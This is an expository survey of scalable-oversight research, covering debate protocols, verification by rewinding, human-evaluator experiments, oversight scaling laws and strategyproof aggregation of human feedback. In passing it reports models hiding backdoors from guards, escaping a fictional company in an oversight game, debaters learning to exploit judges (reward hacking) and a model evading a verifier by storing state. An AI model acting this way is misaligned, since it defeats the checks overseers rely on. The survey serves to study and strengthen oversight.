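The leading attempt at a solution no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a paper that first circulated in June 2025, make Alice the prover, who divides claims into parts, and Bob the estimator, who only says how likely each part is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

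1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice calls Bob's probability too low, too high or about right. She then divides the question into q subclaims. A rule that everyone has accepted beforehand, such as "yes if most subclaims are true", turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to the question.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A trusted random draw from these probabilities picks one combination, and the rule turns it into a yes (1) or a no (0).
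4. If Alice called Bob's earlier probability too low, she receives the result of the draw minus that probability. If she called it too high, she receives the reverse, and if she called it about right, nothing. Bob loses whatever she gains.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, starting from the probability Bob has just given it.
6. At the end, a human judgement replaces the random draw. The person judges evidence from a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate.

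Suppose Bob gives a 30% chance that the program keeps every customer, and Alice says this is too low. She divides the claim into two subclaims that must both be true, and Bob gives each a 90% chance, independently of the other. Together these imply 81%, which contradicts his 30% in the direction Alice predicted, so she gains 0.51 on average. Bob could have stayed consistent by giving each subclaim a 55% chance. But if Alice knows that both are true, she can call either estimate too low, and he faces the same choice again. Eventually he contradicts himself or reaches the human judgement.

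The protocol multiplies the rewards by weights that grow in each round, so that Alice's gain when Bob is finally caught outweighs anything she lost earlier. Each weight is ρ times the one before, where ρ is the stability parameter explained below. With ρ = 4 and two rounds of division, the weights are:

| Stage | What determines Alice's reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Whether a draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer | 1/64 |
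| First division | Bob's first probability against his estimates for the subclaims | 1/16 |
| Second division | Bob's probability for the chosen subclaim against his next estimates | 1/4 |
| End | Bob's last probability against the human judgement | 1 |

An obfuscated argument now earns Alice very little. Suppose she divides a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob answers that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be it, which is consistent with his initial answer that the original claim is false. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a true one, as she probably will, his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because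 ten separate estimates of 90%, treated as independent, would imply a 35% chance that the original claim is true.

### What the main theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of rounds of division, and suppose the questions come from some fixed distribution.

The completeness part protects an honest Alice. Suppose that on all but a share γ of questions her model can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up, and that on all but a share γ the decomposition is ρ-stable. She then has a strategy that earns an average reward of at least

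1/ρ^(d+1)

on all but a share 2γ of questions, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

The soundness part limits a dishonest one. For every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who holds her average reward, taken over all questions, to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where a smaller η requires a more powerful Bob. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, an honest Alice can earn at least 0.0156 where the conditions hold. One who answers 70% of questions correctly earns at most 0.0109 plus η. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, provided that η is small compared with these already small rewards.

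Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, and in the theorem his size grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

where n is the length of the question and each unit may consult Alice's model once. The factor 2^(3q) reflects the cost of handling every combination of subclaims. A corollary states that Alice answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in any equilibrium where she commits to a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can. To get 95% with three subclaims per division, ρ = 2 and five rounds, we need ε = 0.01 and η = 1/6,400. The bound on Bob's size is then more than a trillion times the length of the question, before any constant that the formula leaves out. Alice's model must also be able to answer every subclaim, and the decomposition must be stable, on all but one question in 6,400. A trained Bob might manage with far less,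 but the theorem doesn't establish that.

The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because it requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but developers would have to rely on ordinary training to find one.

The guarantee also holds only on average, so Alice can still win with a wrong answer to a particular question. In return, Bob no longer has to know where the fault is, and the protocol repairs the belief link even when neither debater can locate it. The protocol still relies on an honest and correct human judgement at the end.

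### What stability demands

A decomposition is ρ-stable if small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε, whether the errors occur together or separately.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Picking the 17 at random is the easiest way to do this without making any single study look suspicious, and it gives each study a 26% chance of being wrong. The conclusion then fails every time, so ρ is about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, a single error overturns the majority and ρ is 50.

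An argument whose subclaims must all be true is just as fragile. With ten subclaims, a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion wrong every time, so ρ is 10. The customer program has the same problem because one faulty line makes the whole program fail. Halving it repeatedly gives ρ = 2 at each division, but after 16 halvings the errors can grow by a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536. That is more than the number of lines, so checking every line would take no more work.

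Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice should instead supply overlapping evidence, such as many tests, none of which has to be decisive. They consider fragile arguments suspicious anyway when every step depends on imprecise human judgement. For mathematical proofs, where fragility is unavoidable, they suggest having a computer check the steps.

If Alice knows the right answer but has only a fragile argument for it, she loses. The protocol needs stability only to be useful, since the limit on a dishonest Alice's reward holds without it. Stability was also hard to define correctly. The paper's first version defined it using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error that three of the paper's current authors found and fixed.

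### A simpler protocol and a limit on all of them

Those three later developed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice divides a claim into subclaims and states an answer for each. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for the next round. A person judges the last round.

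Bob can pick subclaims without knowing which are false, but he needs to pick them with the right probabilities. He gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible. He then picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to their weights. The smallest possible sum, called fractional block sensitivity, serves as ρ. In the drug example, Bob gives each of the 66 favourable studies a weight of 1/17, for a sum of about 3.9.

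If Alice's conclusion is wrong, correcting all her false answers would change it. Those answers therefore have total weight at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies to that false answer in the next round, so after d rounds he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

If each claim is divided into 99 subclaims over three rounds, a full search would cover 970,299 final claims. If ρ is 4, Bob catches a false answer in at least one debate in 64, so about 300 debates give a 99% chance of catching it. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement for the same tree, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 claims.

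The guarantee now applies to each question separately instead of on average. Honest play is also best for each debater whatever the other does, so developers don't have to rely on Bob finding the right response to one particular Alice. But an honest Alice must still be able to answer all the subclaims, and people must still be right to accept the rule that leads from the subclaims to the conclusion. For example, if support from most studies is a poor reason to trust a drug, sampling the studies carefully won't make the conclusion reliable.

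Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better. Suppose ρ is at least a given size at every division and the final claims are all different. Then any method that can only ask people questions needs a number of human judgements proportional to ρ^d to reliably tell a true conclusion from a false one. A better protocol would require either more knowledge of how people reach their judgements or problems with additional structure.

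### Checking one system without an opponent

A second debater lets the evaluator verify computations that depend on human judgement. Older results in computer science let a single untrusted system prove its answers to a weak verifier, but they require a complete mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgement. Chen and colleagues remove the need for a second debater by assuming that the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers change. A false output then requires more than that fraction of false answers, which the verifier can look for with spot checks. If at least 1% of the answers are false, 300 random checks will find one with at least 95% probability.

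The difficulty is making the system commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on developers' control of the machine the model runs on. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another, so the model can't adapt one answer to the other questions. The number of human judgements grows in proportion to 1/ε, not with the size of the computation. In a test with a small image classifier in place of the human, the verifier made a median of about 76 queries, although the largest computation contained 67 million. The protection disappears if the model can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't reset.

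These proofs don't depend on one of two models being truthful, but the developers have to specify the computation beforehand instead of letting Alice divide the question as she goes. Robustness also helps when evaluators make mistakes. If they are wrong about less than a fraction ε of the answers, the output is the same as if they had been right about all of them. However, their mistakes have to be rare among the specific questions they are asked during the computation.

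### Evaluators who are wrong about the small questions

Debate can lead an engineer to a faulty line of code, but the engineer will think the line is correct if they have never considered that customers might share a name. In a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving, then at UK AISI, suggests a way to allow for such errors without knowing where they are. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution.

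Bob can now also choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the distribution, and replace a person's answer with any other whenever the debate puts one of those questions to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any errors of this size. A reply under UK AISI's agenda proposes that the protocol report uncertainty whenever some choice of errors could flip the answer.

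Suppose ε is 1% and Alice defends the customer program with the opinions of twenty engineers on how it handles names. If questions about names make up only 0.5% of the distribution, Bob can overturn all twenty opinions at once. Alice would do better with different kinds of evidence, such as a count of customers before and after the program runs. The protocol only prevents a verdict from depending on the engineers' answers. It doesn't determine whether they are right about names, and by the two-world argument it couldn't do so from their answers alone.

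The set may be far too large for Bob to write down, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. For each question, Cliff decides whether to reject the human answer and is then reset. Sampling questions from the distribution shows whether Cliff rejects too many answers. But Cliff has to work out a good rule before the debate starts, which could be very hard.

A deeper problem is choosing the distribution of questions on which to assume people are rarely wrong. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could steer them towards strange questions that almost all fall within that 1%. Developers can instead use the questions that debates actually produce, but it is much harder to believe that people are rarely wrong about those.

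Commenters on the post raised two further objections. One was that nobody can measure ε directly on questions without known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison, or that developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little. The second method finds roughly the largest ε at which the system is still useful, but that value may be smaller than people's actual error rate. The other objection was that everything relevant to a narrow question might make up less than a fraction ε of the distribution. Bob could then overturn all the evidence, and the protocol would report uncertainty even when people were right.

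Shared errors can also make an argument look more stable than it is. If all 66 favourable drug studies rely on the same flawed dataset and no evaluator knows it, people will approve each study they see, and sampling more studies won't reveal the flaw. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper about using AI systems for alignment research, argues that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

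Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, assume that a claim is true or false regardless of what anybody thinks and that the person checking it can make mistakes, whereas most debate theory uses human answers to define what is correct. The person questions a single model about parts of its argument and accepts the claim after enough successful checks, but rejects it if any check fails or time runs out before that. For instance, a conference organiser might pick one of a schedule's J requirements at random to check. If the schedule has a conflict, a correct check finds it with a probability of at least 1/J.

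Zhang and colleagues bound the chance of ever accepting a false claim, whatever the model says, using two limits for every round: how often a correctly performed check would pass a false claim, and how often the person performs the check wrongly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these limits are 50% and 2%, and that the model answers adequately when its claim is true. A false claim then passes each check at most 52% of the time. Its chance of passing five checks is at most 3.8%, while a true claim's is at least 90%. For ten checks, the figures are 0.1% and 82%. Adding checks therefore lets through fewer false claims but rejects more true ones, and this trade-off is worse when the evaluator is tired.

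Dividing the work helps if the small checks are sufficiently easier to do correctly than the whole task. In one example, five small random checks of a matrix multiplication meet both error targets, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same effort doesn't. The example assumes how difficult each task is, and the paper's simulations use a second language model in place of the person, so neither shows how often people make these mistakes.

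The limits on evaluator error must hold for whatever the model chooses to present. Irving's proposal allows for an evaluator who is always wrong about some small, unknown set of questions, but Zhang and colleagues' proof requires a known limit on error in every check. For example, an organiser who never notices clashes between rooms in different buildings will approve every schedule whose only conflicts are of that kind.

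## What tests of assisted evaluation have found

To test whether help lets people judge work beyond their own ability, researchers need questions that the evaluators can't answer but somebody else can. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which non-experts judge a model's answers with some form of help and researchers compare their judgements with those of experts. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

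Like the weak-to-strong experiments, sandwiching only works on questions that somebody can already answer, so its results may be better than they would be on the problems that matter most.

### People who consult a model

In an early test by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who discussed difficult questions with a language model got more of them right than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest, a less encouraging explanation for part of the gain.

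Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 30, including 10 that the model gets wrong. By answering those 30 and copying the model on the other 70, the person gets 85 right without detecting any errors in the copied answers. A model that also got those 10 questions right would score 85 alone, and the person's help would not raise the score.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Few participants could answer these questions unaided. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. When asked directly, the model got exactly three of each person's four questions right. The conversations raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but people would have reached 75% by copying the model every time.

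Half of these people had also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. They reached 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant benefit overall. The arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers. Seeing the model's answer gave no obvious advantage, though ten people are too few to show that evaluators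 do better without it.

The research left participants more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong, though it should have exposed some of the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who finds support for one claim in an answer may take it as support for the conclusion. The last 39 participants showed the same pattern, even though they could earn $15 for each correct answer.

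Copying the model would have been a good strategy for these participants, because an evaluator who approves every answer is right 75% of the time here. But that feedback is useless for training because it doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

### Advisers, debaters and hidden passages

In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong, and the evaluator decides whether to accept it. Researchers often use consultancy as a baseline for debate. In the usual version, they assign the adviser the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

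Assigned consultancy is much easier for debate to beat than open consultancy. An evaluator who always trusts an assigned adviser is right 50% of the time, while one who always trusts an open adviser is right as often as the adviser, which was 75% of the time in experiments by Recchia and colleagues. As of 2025, they knew of no published test in which any oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the adviser.

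The first experiments with human debaters mostly revealed problems. OpenAI's trials exposed obfuscated arguments, and the Alignment Project notes that dishonest debaters in those trials could also win with ambiguous language. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got better results when models debated questions about a story that the judge could not read. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge. Under consultancy, stronger advisers made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often. That year, Kenton and colleagues extended the work to mathematics, coding and logic, with weak language models as judges, and found smaller gains. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage on reading questions also weakens when the judge can see the passage.

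This suggests that some of the early success came from debaters quoting evidence the judge couldn't see, which helps little when a judge can see all the evidence but can't interpret it.

### Debate as a source of reward labels

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with nothing hidden from the judge. A strong model proposed a solution and defended it, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the proposer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark.

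They scored the judges' labels by macro-F1 because a judge who approves everything can still have high accuracy. The F1 for a verdict combines how often it is right when given with how often it is given when it should be. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of 43%.

| Task | Debaters (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
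|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The two small changes are indistinguishable from zero. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the first gain from 14.0 points to 7.3, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. That is valuable for training because each wrong approval rewards a bad solution.

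Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the other two. With gpt-oss, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% under debate, so adding a critic can reduce how much the judge checks. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

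Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94 to 99% of cases. The theory of debate relies on successive rounds to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check, but these gains came from a single critique. The experiment is therefore good evidence for giving judges an independent critic but weak evidence for longer protocols. The Alignment Project's list of open problems includes testing prover-estimator debate with human participants.

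A computer could also check the answers to these tasks, so the researchers knew when the judge was wrong. Developers have less need for debate on such tasks, because they can base the reward directly on the computer's check. Elasky and colleagues hope critics will also help with research proposals or experimental designs, but they didn't test this.

### Advisers who settle their own disagreements

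Debaters with fixed positions have to keep defending them even after hearing a good objection. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let debaters change their minds. Two advisers look for the claim their disagreement depends on and reconsider their answers, continuing until they agree or reach five turns. A weaker model then reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

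They tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Their average accuracy was:

| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both advisers | 57.0% |
| A disagreement-resolution discussion | 62.1% |

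One of the two advisers was always right at the start, so choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50%, slightly more than debate did. Always trusting the stronger adviser would have scored 64.6%, more than any of the methods, but a judge would need to know which adviser was stronger.

The judge contributed little. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often two models reach the right answer through discussion. When they agree on a wrong answer, the judge rarely rejects it. The gain over debate also varied, averaging 21.3 points with one pair of advisers and 4.3 with the other. When the researchers used stronger judges, debate scored about 3 points higher.

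Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason honestly, but training could easily undermine that assumption. If developers rewarded both advisers whenever the judge accepted their answer, the advisers would get the same reward for agreeing on any plausible answer as for finding the right one. The experiments involved no training, so they don't show how much this would matter.

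### Oversight across a growing gap

These experiments compare methods for particular judges and advisers, but developers also need to know what happens as systems pull further ahead of their evaluators. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent trying to get past it. Each model has one rating for general ability, taken from a chatbot leaderboard, and separate ratings for its skill as guard and as opponent in each game. The gap between the guard's rating and the opponent's sets the odds of a win, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and each extra 400 points multiplies those odds by ten.

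The researchers had language models play every role in four games. In debate, the guard was a judge who could not see any source article. In the other three, guards looked for backdoors hidden in programs, tried to identify the killer in the party game Mafia, or tried to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company. Stronger judges did better in debate, but stronger debaters were no better at fooling them. In the backdoor game, extra ability helped attackers more than guards, mainly because stronger attackers' backdoors worked more often, not because they were harder to spot.

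Recchia and colleagues offer a less encouraging explanation for the debate result. The questions stayed equally hard as the judges got stronger, so stronger judges may have known more of the answers without being any better at evaluating arguments.

Engels and colleagues also calculated whether developers could oversee a much stronger model in several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the guard for the next. Suppose a guard is evenly matched in some game with an opponent 400 points above it in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Overseeing that opponent directly succeeds 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, each is easier and succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed only 56%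 of the time because there are more chances to fail.

Using the ratings from their experiments and the best number of steps, they estimated the chance of success across a gap of 400 points:

- debate: 51.7%
- Mafia: 13.5%
- backdoors: 10.0%
- escape: 9.4%

The estimates fall further for stronger opponents. Debate's lead is misleading because its 51.7% is barely better than guessing. A judge who guesses at random picks the right side half the time, while a random guard almost never wins the other games. The team ran only single steps and multiplied the estimated chances together, so the figures assume that failures at different steps are independent.

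### From better labels to better policies

More accurate labels don't necessarily produce a better policy. Raychev and colleagues had already found that judges who agreed more often with the gold standard could train worse policies. Elasky and colleagues didn't train a policy on their labels, so they didn't test whether those labels would produce a better one.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests debate during training, with a model supplying the feedback. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately weakened the judge and compared three formats: an answer alone, an answer followed by an opponent's criticism, and the same exchange with a reply to the criticism. The judge's verdicts stayed most reliable during training when the format included a reply, and least reliable when the judge saw only the answer. The policies' accuracy on validation problems followed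 the same order. Policies trained with the weakened judge and a reply were nearly as accurate as those trained with a standard judge and criticism but no reply.

In preliminary runs, the reply gave no advantage with the standard judge, whose verdicts were already holding up. The researchers suggest that how quickly a judge deteriorates may matter more than how accurate it is at any one time. This could explain why rebuttals didn't help in tests on a fixed set of answers, such as Elasky's. Training keeps changing the arguments the judge assesses, and a reply may become useful only once the policy has learned to exploit the judge. But debate doesn't remove that danger. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites another experiment from the same year, in which debate training raised accuracy in mathematics but the debaters also learned to exploit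 the judge.

That paper's main result, stated in its title, also makes it harder to apply the other findings to people, because Elasky, Jiang and Engels all used models as judges. If people correct their mistakes through debate and weaker models don't, these experiments may underestimate how much debate would help human evaluators.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Debate and consultancy still require someone to judge the whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers questions that span several fields when each expert knows only one. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but able to rule out heart disease.

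Suppose the customer program has a fault in one of four components, and a different engineer understands each one. An AI system names the component it thinks is faulty. The developers pick an engineer at random and ask whether the fault is in that engineer's component. A "yes" locates the fault, and a "no" rules out one component.

The "no" answers are enough to estimate how accurate the system is. Let K be the number of options, A the system's accuracy, and r the share of "no" cases in which the system chose the option that the expert ruled out. If the experts are right, a correct system answer never matches a ruled-out option. An incorrect one is equally likely to match any of the K − 1 wrong options, so it matches the ruled-out one with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

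r = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

and rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1)r

With four components and a match rate of 0.1, the system's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7. The developers can calculate this without knowing where the faults are.

Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the method needs more of them. Yin and colleagues show that, with K options and accuracy A, matching the precision of n full answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rule-outs. That is about 3.9 times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 times as many with sixteen options and 20% accuracy. The problem appeared when a model had to assign Japanese financial reports to one of sixteen industries. On the smaller version of that dataset, rule-outs alone gave an average accuracy estimate of 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points across three runs, while ordinary labels gave 19.4%. Combining the two kinds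 of label usually produced steadier estimates than either kind alone.

The formula also depends on drawing the ruled-out option uniformly at random from the wrong ones. If engineers instead rule out the component that is most obviously not at fault, the system will rarely have named it. If the system's wrong answers match the ruled-out option one time in ten instead of one time in three, a system with 70% accuracy has a match rate of 0.03 and an estimated accuracy of 91%. If engineers always rule out whichever wrong component the system named, the match rate is 0.3 and the estimate falls to 10%. More data would make both estimates more precise but would not correct them. Picking the engineer at random avoids the problem, because the engineer no longer decides which component to discuss.

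Yin and colleagues also used rule-outs to improve AI systems. They searched automatically for ways to organise calls to a language model and scored each candidate by its match rate. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, though the results may be slightly inflated because the team used the better of two versions of the score for each benchmark.

All the rule-outs in these experiments came from known answers, so the "experts" never made a mistake. Real engineers might fail to recognise a fault in their own component, or deny it to avoid blame. If they wrongly rule out their component in 20% of the cases where it is at fault, about 6% of all rule-outs eliminate the right answer. A system that is 70% accurate, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the engineers', would then appear to be 59% accurate. Training on these false rule-outs would penalise the system for naming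 the component that is actually at fault.

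## Evaluators who want to steer the result

An engineer who understands a program completely may still judge it dishonestly, because the judgement affects what later models write. Suppose three engineers report how heavily a model should comment its code, on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 2, 3 and 10. Averaging the reports rewards exaggeration, as with the office thermostat. Honest reports average 5, but the engineer who wants 2 can lower the average to 4.3 by reporting 0. In equilibrium the engineer who wants 3 also reports 0, and the average falls to 3.3.

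Using the median instead of the average removes this incentive, and honest reports then produce 3. If each engineer's loss is proportional to the distance between the chosen setting and their favourite, the median is also best for the group, because the distances add up to 8, compared with 10 at the average.

This works because the engineers have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has one favourite setting and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin showed that, for such preferences, the median belongs to a family of strategyproof rules, under which nobody gains by lying. These rules add fixed artificial reports to the real ones before taking the median. For example, with two artificial reports of 10, the median is the highest of the three engineers' reports.

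Evaluators with other preferences can gain by misreporting. Suppose an engineer most wants no comments (0), would settle for full documentation (10), and hates anything in between. If the other two evaluators report 5 and 10, an honest report of 0 makes the result 5, the worst outcome for this engineer. A false report of 10 makes the result 10, their second choice.

### Choosing among three or more options

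Most choices between policies don't lie on a single scale, and two theorems limit what a strategyproof rule can do when people may rank the options in any order.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers voting rules that always pick a single winner. If at least three options can win, a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter always gets their favourite of those options. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof and has no dictator.

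Allan Gibbard's 1977 theorem covers rules that take rankings and may choose at random. It requires that an honest ranking give each voter the best average result, however strongly they prefer one option to another. Every rule that meets this condition is a random mixture of unilateral rules, which depend on only one voter's ranking, and duples, which always choose between the same two options. If the rule must also never pick an option when everyone prefers some other one, the only possibility left is random dictatorship, which draws a voter with fixed probabilities and picks that voter's favourite.

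*Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes the revelation principle, which limits what developers can achieve by letting evaluators exaggerate and then correcting for it. If a rule produces some result when people misreport in equilibrium, another rule can produce the same result with honest reporting as an equilibrium, by applying the same exaggerations to their honest reports. The principle also holds for strategies that are best whatever others do, so the two theorems also apply to correction schemes in which evaluators have such strategies.

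### How one evaluator can change the policy

Ordinary RLHF does not use a strategyproof rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Siththaranjan and colleagues, who found that training on pooled comparisons implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many comparisons it wins. They also showed that this gives evaluators a reason to misreport their preferences.

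Suppose five evaluators each compare every pair among four programs. Three rank them A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. Program A wins 13 comparisons and B wins 12. If one of B's supporters falsely claims that A is worse than both C and D, A drops to 11 wins and B comes first. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, cautions that the match with the Borda count can fail in practice, for instance when developers collect more comparisons of some kinds of output than others.

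Evaluators can also exaggerate how much they care by choosing more consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if someone picks A over B 99% of the time instead of 73%, A's estimated lead in their preferences rises from 1 point to 4.6.

Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that fit a separate reward function for each evaluator. Each function is a weighted sum of known features of the output, and the goal is to maximise the average of the evaluators' true rewards. Suppose one evaluator cares only about a program's speed and another only about its readability. Program A scores 0.5 on each, while B scores 0.75 for speed and 0 for readability. If both evaluators report honestly, A has the higher total reward, 1 against 0.75. But if the first evaluator claims to dislike readability as much as they like speed, the reported totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. Training then favours B,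 which raises the first evaluator's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers the true total from 1 to 0.75.

A single evaluator can do far more damage. Suppose ten honest evaluators each give correctness a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about a house style. Program A is almost perfectly correct. Program B is useless except for a little of the house style, worth 0.01 to the eleventh evaluator. It also has many blank lines, which nobody cares about. If the method accepts weights of up to 10, the eleventh evaluator can report a weight of 10 on blank lines. B's reported total is then 9.9995 to A's 9.9990, so the method picks B, and the true total falls from about 10 to 0.01.

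This example follows the construction in the paper's proof. It depends on a rule that lets one person claim as much weight as the other ten combined. If the developers rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall strength, A would win easily. Rescaling would limit the damage, but it wouldn't make the method strategyproof, because evaluators could still misstate which features they care about.

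### What strategyproof training costs

Switching to a strategyproof method has its own cost. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method with k evaluators has a worst-case shortfall of at least

(k − 1)/k

when the best average reward is about 1. Equivalently, the method can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable average. With ten evaluators, the shortfall can be 0.9, however much data the developers collect.

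The proof treats training as a voting rule and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose the rule makes one of ten evaluators a dictator, who slightly prefers program A to program B. The other nine love B and get nothing from A. Choosing A produces an average reward of 0.1, while B would have produced almost 1. A rule that can only choose between two fixed programs does even worse if both are worthless and a third is excellent.

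For methods that choose at random, the proof has a gap. It treats all of Gibbard's unilateral rules as dictatorships, but a unilateral rule need not pick the voter's favourite. For example, a rule could draw an evaluator at random and flip a coin between that person's top two options. No evaluator would gain by lying. In the case the paper uses to prove the bound, all evaluators have different favourites but share a second choice that is nearly as good. The rule picks this shared option half the time, so with ten evaluators its shortfall is about 0.45 instead of 0.9.

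Moving the shared option to third place would defeat this rule, so the bound may still be true. But the proof also checks only one set of preference strengths for each ranking, while Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be best for all of them. Rules that respond to preference strength are harder to analyse. Describing all the strategyproof ones is a long-standing open problem, according to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026).

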